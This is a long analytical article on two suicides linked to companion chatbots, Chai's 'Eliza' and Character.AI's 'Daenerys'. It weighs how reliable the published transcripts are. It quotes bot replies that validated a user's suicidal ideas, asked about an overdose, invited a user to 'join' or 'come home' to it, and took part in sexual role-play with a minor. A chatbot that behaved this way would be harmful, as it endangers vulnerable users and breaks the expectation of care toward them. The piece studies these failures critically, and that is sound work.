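# The Chai and Character.AI suicide cases of 2023 and 2024: what the chatbot transcripts show

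## What happened to the two users, and what were the apps they talked to?

The Chai and Character.AI suicide cases concern two people who died after long and intense use of companion chatbots, which are built for ongoing personal conversation, friendship or romance rather than for tasks. One was a Belgian man in his thirties, who died in early 2023 after talking for six weeks with a bot called Eliza on the app Chai. The other was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, who died on 28 February 2024 after ten months on Character.AI. He talked mostly to a bot playing Daenerys Targaryen, a princess from the television series *Game of Thrones*. A Belgian newspaper and a US lawsuit made parts of the two users' chat logs public, and people have argued since about what the bots were doing in those conversations.

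### Pierre

Almost everything known about the Belgian man comes from one interview with his widow, La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here*, published on 28 March 2023. She wanted to shield her two young children, so the paper called her Claire and her husband Pierre. She would not give the date of his death. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* puts it "a few weeks" before the interview, and other Belgian journalists had heard of the case weeks before La Libre published it, so he probably died no later than early March.

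By Claire's account, all was well until about two years earlier. Pierre worked as a researcher in the health sector, and his employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate. Disappointed by the results of his latest publication, he put the thesis aside and began reading about climate change with his usual thoroughness, until it became an obsession. He cut himself off from his family and told Claire that he no longer saw any human solution to global warming and was counting on artificial intelligence to provide a technological one. He also became very religious during this period. About a year before his death, Claire pushed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment. He also saw another psychiatrist occasionally.

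Pierre was already unwell, and already looked to AI for rescue, when he opened the app. He told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot from an American start-up and nothing to worry about. She paid little attention at first, then noticed him typing more and more frantically on his phone and laptop, morning and evening. The conversations began soberly, with overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. Mieke De Ketelaere, the Belgian AI expert who put the family in touch with the newspaper, called the early exchanges "fairly standard" in an interview, *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023). The conversations later turned to love and religion, and Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet. Claire learned what they had discussed only after his death, from the conversations he had saved.

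Little is known about Pierre's medical history. Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had had earlier psychological problems or a psychosis, and whether he took psychiatric medication. Verheyden says in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* that the intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive, and that VRT dropped its plan to take part in the interview with Claire.

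### Sewell Setzer III

Setzer's history is much fuller, though most of it also comes from one side. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed the complaint *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) in federal court on 22 October 2024, with a dated account of his last ten months. A year later the journalist Jesse Barron spent three days with her and reported previously unpublished chats. His article, *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), is the closest thing to a month-by-month record. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), repeats the story but doesn't confirm it, because at that stage a judge has to take the plaintiff's factual claims as true. The ruling also misprints the year of death as 2025.

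Garcia says her son first used Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after he turned 14, and alleges that he downloaded the app from Apple's store. One of those details is probably slightly wrong, because Character.AI didn't release its mobile app until May (Fortune, 2023). He may have started on the website.

At first he chatted with a range of characters. One was a teacher who drew him into sexual role-play. Others presented themselves as therapists, and he told one of these that nobody loved him. By the summer Daenerys had replaced nearly all of them, and he was talking to her almost every day, often sexually, as both a lover and a sibling.

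The people around him saw only the effects. According to Garcia's complaint, he was noticeably withdrawn by May or June 2023 and spending more and more time alone in his bedroom. He quit the school basketball team. On 31 August he received his first demerit, for falling asleep in class the day after a very long session on the app; Barron counts two more in September and seven in October. In September he told a therapist bot that he was thinking of killing himself. Late in the year he began paying for the premium tier with a debit card his parents had given him for vending-machine snacks.

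His parents went through his phone and found nothing worse than TikTok videos. They sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. Barron also mentions high-functioning Asperger's, which his parents thought might explain his troubles. Neither the parents nor the therapist knew that he was using Character.AI. That winter he told Daenerys, too, that he wanted to kill himself.

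The last week is the best-documented part:

- On Friday 23 February 2024 he talked back to a teacher and said he was trying to get expelled. His parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. In his journal that day he described the pain of having "Dany" constantly on his mind.
- Over the following days he tried to reach the app through his mother's Kindle and her work computer. In the journal he wrote of "shifting" to Westeros, the fictional world of *Game of Thrones*, where he believed Daenerys was waiting.
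- He spent Monday and Tuesday evening at his father's house, without the phone.
- On Wednesday 28 February he came back to his mother's house, searched for the phone and found it. He exchanged a few messages with Daenerys about coming home to her, and died that evening.

Garcia, who is a lawyer, got into his account by resetting the password. What she recovered there became the core of her suit.

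### The two apps

Chai and Character.AI worked in much the same way. Each company ran a general language model, and users set it up to play particular characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, by Chai engineers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), uses "chatbot" for the underlying system and "character" for that system when a prompt has told it whom to play and in what situation. A "persona" is either the character a bot plays or the character a user adopts when talking to it.

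Chai was the smaller and rougher of the two apps. Its company, Chai Research, had a handful of employees and an official address in Palo Alto. Users could pick a bot such as "possessive girlfriend" or write a new one, setting its opening message, some facts for it to retain and a prompt to shape the conversation. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), the default bot was named Eliza, but searching for that name also brought up several user-made Elizas with different personalities. La Libre did not report which one Pierre used, which matters because a bot described by its creator as jealous or loving tends to write that way.

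Reporters at the Flemish newspaper De Standaard tried the app around the time La Libre's story came out. A reader's English translation of their article, *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, describes 70 free messages a day, constant prompts to subscribe for €14 a month, and a filter on sexual content that users could switch off. When the reporters posed as a depressed person, the app never referred them to a helpline. Apple's App Store listing, *CHAI*, now shows an 18+ rating, but the rating in early 2023 may have been different. An age limit would not have excluded Pierre, who was an adult. It is unclear how many people used the app. William Beauchamp, a co-founder, told Vice that it had 5 million users, while Fortune, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, put its downloads below one million in July 2023.

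La Libre wrongly described Eliza as a product of "ChatGPT technology". Chai had started from GPT-J, a free model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from the research group EleutherAI, and trained it further. Irvine and colleagues report that ordinary conversational data made the bot bland, so they used novels, screenplays and other literature. A second, smaller model then chose among several candidate replies, favouring those likely to keep the user talking. Thomas Rialan, the other co-founder, told Vice that it would be unfair to blame EleutherAI, because Chai had done all the work of making the model "more emotional, fun and engaging".

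De Ketelaere noticed outbursts such as "Oh, God no…" in Eliza's replies and suspected that a person was amusing himself at Pierre's expense. She later found that the platform's rules barred bot creators from typing replies live, though they could give a bot sample dialogue. A model trained on fiction produces such exclamations on its own, so a human prankster isn't needed to explain them.

Character.AI was much bigger than Chai. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in November 2021 after leaving Google, where they had worked on conversational models, and opened the website in September 2022. By May 2023 the company was reporting close to 200 million visits a month and more than 10 million user-made characters. The company ran the app on its own models, which it described as trained from the start "with conversation in mind".

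To make a character, a user filled in a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and a longer "definition", which usually held sample dialogue. The creator wrote only the character's greeting, and the model generated all of its later lines. Creators could not see other people's conversations with their characters, and the model could depart from their instructions. A tester for Garcia's legal team wrote in one character's definition that she would never kiss anyone, but the character kissed someone within a few exchanges. Users could also describe themselves. Setzer went by Aegon, Daenero and Jaeden Targaryen, names that made him a member of Daenerys's royal house.

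Several smaller features of the app affect how one reads his chats. While a reply was loading, the screen showed the three dots that messaging apps use to show someone is typing. Users could edit a bot's replies, which were then labeled "edited", and some of the messages Garcia recovered carry that label. The premium tier cost $9.99 a month and gave users faster responses and early access to new features. Small type on the screen read, "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" Garcia's lawyers argue that the bots undid this warning by insisting, when asked, that they were real people.

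Until the summer of 2024, the app stores listed Character.AI as suitable from the age of 12. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* notes that the company's own minimum age was 13, or 16 in the European Union, and that it did not check users' ages. Setzer met the company's age requirement. The rating rose to 17+ only after his death. According to a court filing by the Kentucky Attorney General, the company later announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s on 24 November 2025.

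### How a language model continues a conversation

A language model is a program that predicts text. In training it takes in a passage, produces a guess at the next word, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the word which really came next becomes a little more probable. After a vast number of such steps it can assign, for any text so far, a probability to every possible next word:

$$P(w_t \mid w_1, w_2, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

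Here $w_t$ is the next word (strictly a "token", which may be only part of a word), and the terms after the bar are everything before it.

A chat app produces conversation by having a language model continue an unfinished document. Roughly, the software puts the character's description at the top, then any sample dialogue, then the recent messages in order, each labeled with the speaker's name, and then the bot's name with nothing after it. The model computes probabilities for the next word. The software picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the document and runs the model again, until the bot's line is complete. When the user replies, the process repeats with the longer document.

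Suppose the description presents a queen parted from her lover, and forty messages of longing follow. The user then writes that he will be home soon. The chatbot will probably reply with some version of "hurry", because that is nearly always the queen's next line in novels and scripts. Nothing in the document indicates that "home" might mean death to the user. If he had written plainly that he wanted to kill himself, the queen would probably have pleaded with him, as characters in stories usually do. Barron describes this sensitivity to wording in Setzer's chats.

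The same mechanism explains why a bot's remarks about itself are poor evidence. Eliza told Pierre that she remembered an earlier discussion. De Ketelaere calls this a lie, though "a plausible line of dialogue" would be more exact. The model can draw on an earlier conversation only if the software has put that conversation, or a summary of it, back into the text it is continuing, but it may produce the claim to remember either way. Developers can change which continuations are likely through further training, or add a separate filter to the output, but the model still works by continuing a text.

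### Three readings of the chats, and how to tell them apart

One reading is validation: the bot agreed with, praised or mirrored what the user already said or felt. La Libre's journalists described Eliza this way after seeing the logs, writing that she never contradicted Pierre. Garcia (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, described companion chatbots in similar terms, as products whose heightened sycophancy constantly "mirrors and validates" children's emotions. (Sycophancy is the usual name for validation that training has turned into a habit.)

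Another is role-play immersion, in which the bot stayed inside a shared fiction and answered as the character would, even when the user may have meant something real. Both apps were made for role-play. *Chai AI*, by the Australian online safety regulator eSafety, explains that a bot opens with a prompt and then continues the story from the user's responses, so the user can "play along".

The most serious claim is steering, meaning that the bot introduced self-harm, returned to it or invited it beyond what the user's own messages had raised. Garcia's lawyers make this claim. Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations behind the suit, says the system "repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide". A bot can steer a conversation without skill. Saying that it persuaded the user, by changing what they believed or intended through argument or appeal, is a further claim that needs its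 own evidence.

Garcia's side has alleged both validation and steering, which are different accusations. Unlike a bot that steers, one that only mirrors a user will follow them out of a dark subject as readily as into it. Four questions help to tell which of the two a given stretch of chat shows.

If the user first raised the idea of suicide, a later mention by the bot may only echo it. If the bot brought up death when nothing in the user's messages pointed to it, the bot wasn't validating the user's thoughts, but it may have been role-playing, since death is common in tragic romances. It helps to separate explicit talk, which names suicide or killing oneself, from coded talk, which may refer to suicide in other words, such as "coming home" or "joining" the bot, because one party can start the coded talk and the other the explicit.

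*Does the reply only follow the user's last message?* To answer this, we set aside whatever the user had just supplied and look at what the reply added. Often it added a question. Crisis counsellors ask people directly whether they are thinking of suicide and whether they have a plan, so the same question from a bot is not steering in itself. Counsellors ask to get the person to safety, so we judge the bot's question by what the bot did with the answer.

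*Does the bot return to suicide after the user changes the subject?* Garcia's complaint alleges that the bot kept bringing up suicide after a child had mentioned it and tried to move on. That would be strong evidence of steering, because a bot can agree with a user or play out a love story without doing this. This is also the hardest of the four questions to answer, because it takes an unbroken run of messages, and a screenshot may begin just after the user brought up suicide again himself.

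*Does the bot give a reason or an invitation to act?* A bot that says "I understand why you feel that way" does neither. Telling someone that an obstacle need not stop him gives him a reason, and asking him to come soon is an invitation. Either goes beyond mirroring the user, unless he has just asked the bot to say those words.

The list leaves out failure to stop the user, although press accounts of both deaths discuss it heavily. Verheyden thought that if the published excerpt of Pierre's chats showed anything, it was that the bot did not stop him. The lack of a crisis interruption (stepping out of the conversation to show a helpline, end the chat or alert a person) may be a serious fault in a product, but it is not evidence for one of the three readings over another, because a flatterer, an actor in a scene and an instigator would all carry on talking.

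The questions will not always pick out a single reading either, because the readings describe different things. Role-play immersion is about why a reply took its form, while steering is about what it added. In his last messages, Setzer promised to come home, and the Daenerys chatbot asked him to do so as soon as possible. The reply responds to his promise as a waiting lover in a story would, but it is also an invitation and adds an urgency that his promise did not contain.

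## Which of the conversations are public, and how far can they be trusted?

Answering those four questions properly would require each user's complete chat log, with times, and neither log is public. The published material from Pierre's chats consists of thirteen consecutive messages and a few isolated lines, in translation. Much more of Setzer's chats is public, in the original English, but his mother, her lawyers or a reporter chose nearly all of it.

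### Pierre's chats

Pierre had saved the conversations on his computer and phone, and La Libre's journalists had access to them. *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) prints one exchange, which it calls the last and gives "word for word". Seven of the thirteen messages are Eliza's. The article also quotes four fragments of her other replies, one of them a single word. Mieke De Ketelaere, in her interview with Lovens, adds two exclamations and a paraphrase in which Eliza tells Pierre to separate his mind from his body. Together, these come to fewer than a hundred of Eliza's words in English, from six weeks of conversation.

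Very few people have read the rest. Claire, her relatives and La Libre's journalists have, and De Ketelaere evidently has too, since she quotes replies that the main article leaves out. Tim Verheyden writes in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* that VRT and the magazine *Knack* could never examine the case objectively, and he calls the published portion "a very small part". De Standaard took its account of the chats from La Libre. The family does not appear to have sued, so no court has made Chai Research produce its own copy.

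No published account gives the language Pierre and Eliza used. La Libre is a French-language paper, but the chats were probably in English. GPT-J, the model under Chai's bots, was trained mostly on English text, and one of the outbursts De Ketelaere quotes, "Work sucks", reads like an English original. If so, the English versions now in circulation have been translated into French and back, and they differ in small ways. In Belga News Agency's version, Eliza promises that the two will live "as one in heaven", while the version in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has "as one person, in paradise".

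That second version also mixes up "he" and "she", which makes it harder to tell who said what. Only the first line of the closing exchange names its speaker. Readers have to assume that Pierre and Eliza alternate from there, which fits La Libre's remark that the final "Certainly" was Eliza's last word to Pierre.

Retellings have distorted the record more than translation has. In La Libre's article and Belga's version, Pierre raises the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity. In the Inquirer's *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide*, the chatbot suggests the sacrifice to him. This error changes the answer to the main question about the case, because the first account is compatible with the chatbot validating Pierre's idea, while the second would mean it steered him. Even the better account is a summary that Belga attributes to Claire, and nobody has printed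 the messages themselves.

Some readers also wrongly attribute lines to Eliza. The most brutal replies in De Standaard's article, reproduced in the translation *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, come from Shirley, a bot the newspaper's reporters set up. They are evidence about the app, but not about Pierre's conversations.

The closing exchange is also incomplete. It opens with Eliza asking why, if Pierre wanted to die, he had not done it sooner. He must have said something to prompt that question, but the excerpt does not include it. Eliza then refers to an earlier episode of self-harm that the article does not explain. The article also does not date the exchange, so Pierre could have died minutes or days after Eliza's last message.

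### Setzer's chats

Setzer's conversations came to light in three ways. First, according to Barron, a police detective unlocked the phone with the passcode Garcia had given and found the last conversation with Daenerys open on the screen. Garcia then got into the account herself and recovered what Barron calls "some" of the exchanges. Much later, during the lawsuit, her lawyers obtained spreadsheets of chats.

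Garcia's own collection of the conversations was probably incomplete from the start. In the complaint that opened *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), her lawyers list two usernames and add that there may have been others. They had reason to think so, since Setzer had once borrowed his mother's computer for schoolwork and used it to create a new email address for a new Character.AI account. They also refer to the data "remaining accessible" through the identified accounts, which suggests that some data was no longer accessible.

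Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* printed some of the chats in the week of the filing. Garcia's lawyers amended the complaint twice, and Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, attached later filings to her statement to the Senate. The public record of Setzer's chats now looks like this:

| Date | Where the chats appear | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* | Screenshots of sexual role-play with several characters, two extracts about suicide, and the last exchange |
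| October 2024 | Exhibit A to the complaint | One conversation with Daenerys, as 15 pages of images |
| October 2024 | Kevin Roose, *New York Times* | A short exchange about suicide, and the last exchange |
| November 2024 | First amended complaint | Exchanges with Daenerys and Rhaenyra Targaryen, and the last exchange, all typed out in the court's ruling of May 2025 |
| July 2025 | Second amended complaint | Largely the same allegations, with a 16-page exhibit that is apparently Exhibit A again |
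| September 2025 | Brief opposing Noam Shazeer's motion to dismiss | One message from Setzer's last minutes, blacked out |
| October 2025 | Barron, *New York Times Magazine* | Chats with a teacher bot, two therapist bots and Daenerys, several of them printed for the first time |

Exhibit A is the only item that Garcia's lawyers present as a full transcript, and it covers one conversation from ten months of chats. Garcia cited it to the Senate for sexually explicit messages. Her lawyers' brief cites it, along with depositions and the spreadsheets, for messages encouraging suicide as well.

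The two typed transcripts that follow Exhibit A in the court file are probably the legal team's own tests of the app, not more of Setzer's conversations. Both are sexual role-plays in which the user appears only as "Child". One contains a username that isn't either of the two his mother's lawyers identified, and nothing in either transcript connects it to him.

Few of the screenshots in the complaint have dates. The lawyers say one chat took place "sometime prior to his death" and another "on at least one occasion". Two extracts about suicide come from the same conversation, but the lawyers don't say how many messages lie between them. Barron gives a month or a season for most of what he prints, but he too moves between short quotations and his own summary.

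The clearest example of how much the choice of extract matters is a conversation that seems to have reached the public in two pieces, both presumably genuine. The excerpt in the ruling begins with Setzer writing "I won't. Just for you, Dany." He says he will keep living, and asks her not to hurt herself "either". He is most likely answering a plea from Daenerys not to harm himself, but the excerpt leaves out the message before his. She then tells him not to entertain the interest of other women. Barron quotes the same demand, so he is probably drawing on the same conversation, but in his excerpt she has just been urging Setzer to come home as quickly as possible. Someone who read only the ruling would see a jealous bot whose user had promised to stay alive, while Barron's readers would see one urging him to come to her.

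Selection also affects what the public knows about whether the chatbots encouraged Setzer to seek help. Garcia told the Senate that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human who could help. Barron reports that in September 2023 a therapist bot urged Setzer to speak to family or friends or to contact a suicide hotline. Both statements can be true if Garcia meant the Daenerys chatbot. But the complaint's section on his suicidal chats omits the therapist bot, and its reply became public only when Barron reported it a year later.

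Garcia's lawyers had no duty to publish evidence that helped the other side. The chats they choose to release also reach the public through the news. Michigan Public (2024) illustrated its story about a later suit against Character.AI with two chats supplied by the Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the organisations representing Garcia.

Even the famous last exchange is incomplete. The ruling gives four messages, ending with Daenerys's "please do my sweet king". In an interview for CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Garcia described some earlier ones, in which her son told Daenerys that he was scared and missed her, and the bot replied that it missed him too. Her lawyers' brief of September 2025 cites another message, which he sent to the bot minutes before he died. They call it the most significant evidence so far, but its text is left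 blank in the public copy.

Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read her son's final words either, because the company claimed them as trade secrets, though her lawyers have read them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the withheld message came before or after the "sweet king" reply, whether it was explicit or coded, or what the bot answered. A trial would probably have made the message public, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

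### Edited and regenerated replies

Character.AI users could rewrite a bot's replies, so a chat log may not show exactly what the bot wrote. The "edited" label under a reply shows that somebody changed the text after the model produced it. It does not preserve the original or show how much changed, so a corrected name and an entirely new paragraph look the same.

In paragraph 166 of the complaint, Garcia's lawyers acknowledge that she cannot tell whether the original versions of her son's edited replies were "more or less harmful". They add that the company should have the originals. In paragraph 167 they state that nobody edited the messages in the complaint's screenshots except where the label appears. They make both statements "on information and belief", which means that a party believes something without first-hand knowledge. In paragraph 167 they also mention only the possibility that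 an original was more harmful, although they had just conceded that it could have been less harmful.

Character.AI responded that Setzer had written the most sexually graphic replies himself. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, told CBS News that "in a number of instances" the user had rewritten the character's replies to make them explicit. The company was in a position to know, but it was also a defendant, and its statement didn't include the original replies or a count of the edits.

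Ruoti's statement is about sexual content and does not cover the replies about suicide. If the company had found that Setzer wrote those too, it would have had a strong reason to say so, so its silence is weak evidence that he didn't.

Edits can also affect replies that carry no label, because the model continues the conversation as edited. If a user changes a hesitant answer into an eager one, the next reply will tend to be eager too, even though the model wrote all of it. A reader judging an unlabelled reply would therefore want to know whether anything above it was edited, and a cropped screenshot may not show that.

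Character.AI also let users turn down a reply and have the model write another. The rejected versions drop out of the conversation as it continues, and the one that stays carries no mark. This creates a different problem. Let $p$ be the probability that any single attempt produces a certain kind of reply, for instance one that plays along with a dark hint. A user who looks at $n$ attempts will see at least one such reply with probability

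$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 5% chance of giving a particular kind of reply, the chance of getting at least one in ten attempts is about 40%, assuming the attempts are independent. A user who keeps choosing the replies he likes can therefore end up with a conversation full of things the model seldom writes.

Nothing public shows that Setzer did this, or how often. A regenerated reply, unlike an edited one, is still the model's own writing, so it is good evidence of what the app could produce but poor evidence of what it usually produced. Typed transcripts omit even more of what the user did. In one of the "Child" transcripts, the bot sends about twenty messages in a row, with no record of what the tester pressed to get them.

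The published chats also leave out the character's definition. Garcia's lawyers write in their brief that Setzer "created characters" that produced the sexual and suicidal messages. If he set up or customised the Daenerys bot, his instructions would be part of the text that the model was continuing.

### Which conclusions survive the gaps

The transcripts are good evidence that a bot wrote a certain thing at least once, since one genuine message is enough to show that. Setzer's last exchange is the most reliable item in either record, because the detective found it on Setzer's phone before Garcia or any lawyer had opened the account. The screenshots about suicide depend more on Garcia's side, but her lawyers were filing them against a company that held the originals, so fabricating them would have been reckless. Pierre's closing exchange has had no comparable test, but De Ketelaere had seen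 the logs and treated the case as real. When reporters approached Chai Research, its founders promised safety improvements and, in their published responses, did not call the chats false.

Claims about frequency are much weaker. La Libre reported that Eliza never contradicted Pierre, which may well be true, but one closing exchange and some fragments cannot confirm it. Garcia's lawyers wrote that Daenerys brought up suicide "over and over". The extracts can show that she did so more than once, but not how often she let the subject drop or how often Setzer brought it back himself.

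It is also hard to establish who raised a subject first. In Pierre's case, the only evidence is the secondhand statement that he proposed the sacrifice. Barron reports that Setzer began the talk of "coming home" in late 2023. This is decent evidence, because Barron had seen far more of the chats than the public has, but it depends on one reporter's reading of an incomplete set.

Arguments based on exact wording are sound for Setzer's conversations but mostly not for Pierre's. For example, in the closing exchange Eliza asks whether Pierre "still" wants to join her. If "still" was in the original, the question was probably a response to a wish he had already expressed. If a translator added it, the question looks more like an invitation that the chatbot initiated.

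Character.AI's bots undoubtedly took part in sexual role-play with Setzer, since many of their replies in those chats carry no "edited" label. But the most graphic lines should not be attributed to the model unless the unedited version is available.

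## What did Eliza say to the Belgian man?

For most of the six weeks, Eliza seems to have agreed with Pierre. La Libre found that the bot had an answer to all his questions and adopted his reasoning "almost systematically". The newspaper compared the bot to a program built to reinforce its user's existing beliefs and feelings, but printed no example of Eliza agreeing with him about the climate.

In the article's English translation, Eliza "even seemed to keep him worried" in one place and "even seemed to push him into his worries" in another. The first wording may mean only that Eliza mirrored Pierre's mood, while the second means that it made his worries worse. Messages from a day when he felt hopeful would help show which it did, since a bot that mirrored him would have been hopeful too, rather than bringing back his worries. No published message shows him in a hopeful mood.

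La Libre also reports that Pierre became convinced through Eliza that robots and artificial intelligence would save the planet. But in the same article, Claire describes him placing all his hopes in AI before she mentions the chatbot, so Eliza more likely reinforced the idea than introduced it.

### Replies that went beyond agreement

The journalists write that Eliza made suggestions of its own as well as agreeing with the man, and that its remarks became "increasingly confusing". They quote three of these remarks.

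When Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza replied, "They are dead." They were alive, and nothing in the article suggests that he thought otherwise, so validation can't explain the reply. The bot shares its name with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote in the 1960s. That program could not have produced this answer because, as Vice explains, it could only reflect users' words back to them. A model trained partly on fiction easily could, especially after a long conversation about the collapse of civilisation. The reply may have been a prediction, a plot twist or nonsense.

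The reply could have done harm. Concern for his family might help keep a man in Pierre's state alive, and Eliza told him there was no longer anyone to be concerned about. If he had already been talking about dying, the reply came close to telling him that his family was no longer a reason to live. La Libre doesn't say when in the six weeks the reply came, so it may have had nothing to do with suicide.

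The line about love is less sinister in context. Pierre asked whether he loved Claire more than Eliza, and the bot answered, "I feel that you love me more than her." Belga News Agency wrote that Eliza "tries to convince" him of this, which makes one answer to his own question sound like a sustained effort. The bot gave the flattering answer, as a jealous lover in a story would, and nothing in the line concerns death.

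La Libre reports that "a little further on" Eliza told Pierre she would stay with him forever and that they would live together "as one person, in paradise". If the article follows the order of the chats, the promise grew out of their talk about love. Many love songs make the same promise, but Pierre had become very religious, and to a believer paradise is where people go when they die, so this may be coded talk about death. Given his religious interests, he quite likely introduced the vocabulary himself. Because the line doesn't ask him to do anything, it is weak evidence of steering on its own, though it affects how one reads Eliza's later question about "joining" her.

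The advice to separate his mind from his body, which Mieke De Ketelaere paraphrased for Lovens, could be a remark about meditation or a claim that he would survive the death of his body. The second would give a man considering suicide a reason to act. De Ketelaere clearly found the advice alarming, but she doesn't say what came before it in the conversation.

### The offer of sacrifice

According to Claire, the conversations turned mystical at some point, and Pierre himself proposed the sacrifice. This detail is somewhat more credible because she blamed Eliza for her husband's death, and her case would have been stronger if the bot had asked for the sacrifice.

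Pierre's offer depended on Eliza's consent, so the bot's reply may be the most important message of the six weeks. Nobody has published it. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) states that the chatbot "seemed to encourage him in this", and Belga reported that it did not try to dissuade him. Both were summarising La Libre, which doesn't quote the reply either.

Eliza probably accepted the exchange Pierre proposed, since it had agreed with nearly all of his other reasoning. Validation is hard to separate from steering here because agreeing to an exchange, unlike agreeing with an opinion, gives the other person a reason to carry out his half, and Pierre's half was to die. If Eliza answered with some version of "yes, I will save them", the reply steered him even though every element of the bargain was his.

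The conversations also mentioned suicide explicitly. De Ketelaere complained that the chat carried on "as if nothing had happened" after the word "suicide" came up, though she doesn't say who used it first. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, told the newspaper *Le Soir*, in remarks quoted by Vice, that the conversation history included "concrete exchanges on the nature and modalities of suicide". If he was right, the logs contain something worse than anything published, and La Libre may have deliberately withheld it, as newspapers generally avoid describing suicide methods. It isn't clear whether Dewitte had read the logs himself.

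### The closing exchange

The closing exchange has thirteen messages, and six of Eliza's seven are questions. Pierre answers five of them briefly and responds to the sixth with his only request. Eliza's questions therefore set nearly every subject in this passage.

The exchange opens with Eliza asking, "If you wanted to die, why didn't you do it sooner?" Pierre must already have spoken of wanting to die, so Eliza was not introducing the idea, but it was asking him to explain his delay. A crisis counsellor might ask a similar question about what had kept him alive until now, in order to find those reasons and build on them. Pierre answered that he probably hadn't been ready. That leaves open the possibility that he now was, and a counsellor would have stopped to ask, but Eliza moved on.

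Eliza then asked whether he had been thinking of her when he took an overdose. "Obviously…", he replied. The question presents an act of self-harm as a possible sign of love. If Pierre was thinking of her, he had already met her, so the overdose happened within the six weeks and cannot be the crisis that took him to an emergency department about a year before his death. The article doesn't mention an overdose anywhere else. Either La Libre left out a very recent suicide attempt, or the overdose happened only in the story that Pierre and the bot were telling each other.

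Eliza then asked whether he had ever been suicidal before. The question is strange straight after a discussion of an overdose, and it reads like an item from a clinic's questionnaire. The abrupt shift suggests that the model was producing one plausible question after another without any plan.

Pierre answered that he had been suicidal once, after receiving what he "considered a sign" from Eliza. His wording suggests that he knew he was interpreting. When she asked what the sign was, he said it was a verse from the Bible. The bot may have quoted the verse to him, in which case a message that would look harmless to almost anyone helped set off suicidal thoughts. Or he may have come across it elsewhere and believed that Eliza had sent it, in which case nothing the bot wrote was responsible. Either way, searching the logs for dangerous replies would probably miss the moment Pierre remembered.

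Eliza then asked, "But you still want to join me?" and Pierre said yes, he wanted to. He had been talking to her on the app for weeks, so "join" can hardly mean meeting her there. Her message doesn't mention death, but it came after a promise of life together in paradise and eight messages after a question about why he hadn't died sooner. The natural meaning is that he would join her by dying.

Eliza responded by asking whether the man wanted to ask her anything. He asked for a hug, and Eliza replied "Certainly," which was her last word to him.

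### Steering, or a pact already made?

These questions are the best evidence of steering in Pierre's case because mirroring alone would not have produced them. His answers were short and mostly about the past. A bot that only reflected them would have talked about not being ready, or about the Bible verse. Eliza instead turned from the verse to what he wanted now and described dying as a way of being with her, which is an invitation or something very close to one. Pierre hadn't tried to change the subject, so the passage doesn't show whether Eliza would have steered him back to it.

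Eliza also didn't act as a counsellor would, because it asked, got a clear yes, and then did nothing to make him safer. Tim Verheyden is therefore too lenient when he concludes in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* that the excerpt shows at most a bot that failed to stop him. A bot that said nothing would also have failed to stop him, but Eliza was asking most of the questions.

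Eliza's questions can also be read as role-play immersion, with the bot following Pierre's script to its end. Her messages refer to his wish to die, an overdose, and a desire to join her that he "still" has, all of which must have come up earlier. If he had written shortly beforehand that he was ready to give his life, that Eliza would then save the planet, and that the two of them would be together afterwards, the model would have been continuing a text that already contained a pact on his terms. The heroine of such a story would naturally ask whether he still meant it, and "join" might have been his own word. His request for a hug would belong to the same farewell scene.

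This reading fits Claire's account of a mystical turn and an offer of sacrifice, and it explains the word "still" better than any alternative, if that word was in the original. But a model can only continue a pact that appears in the text it has been given, so an earlier agreement would not explain the reply unless it was in that text. Eliza had to ask what her own "sign" was, which hints that the software wasn't supplying the full history. The pact could have been in the text even if the Bible verse wasn't, since Pierre could have restated the pact minutes earlier, while the verse had come up weeks before.

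A pact would only partly excuse the bot, because steering includes returning to self-harm or inviting it, as well as introducing it. If a friend had asked Pierre whether he still wanted to go through with dying, heard him say yes, and then asked if he had any questions, nobody would say the friend had merely gone along with him. But if Pierre had just volunteered that he wanted to join Eliza, her question added little beyond asking him to confirm it. If he hadn't, Eliza was reviving the plan unprompted.

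On the published evidence, the most likely account is that Pierre introduced the idea of dying and Eliza helped keep him committed to it. At least some of the romance came from Eliza, as did the questions at the end. The evidence doesn't show that the bot gave him the idea or argued him into anything. Three unpublished messages could confirm or overturn this account: whatever Pierre wrote just before the closing exchange, Eliza's answer to his offer of sacrifice, and the first message from either of them that used the word "join".

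### What happened when reporters tried the app

Two news organisations tested Chai after Pierre's death, and their results are often cited as if they were part of his story.

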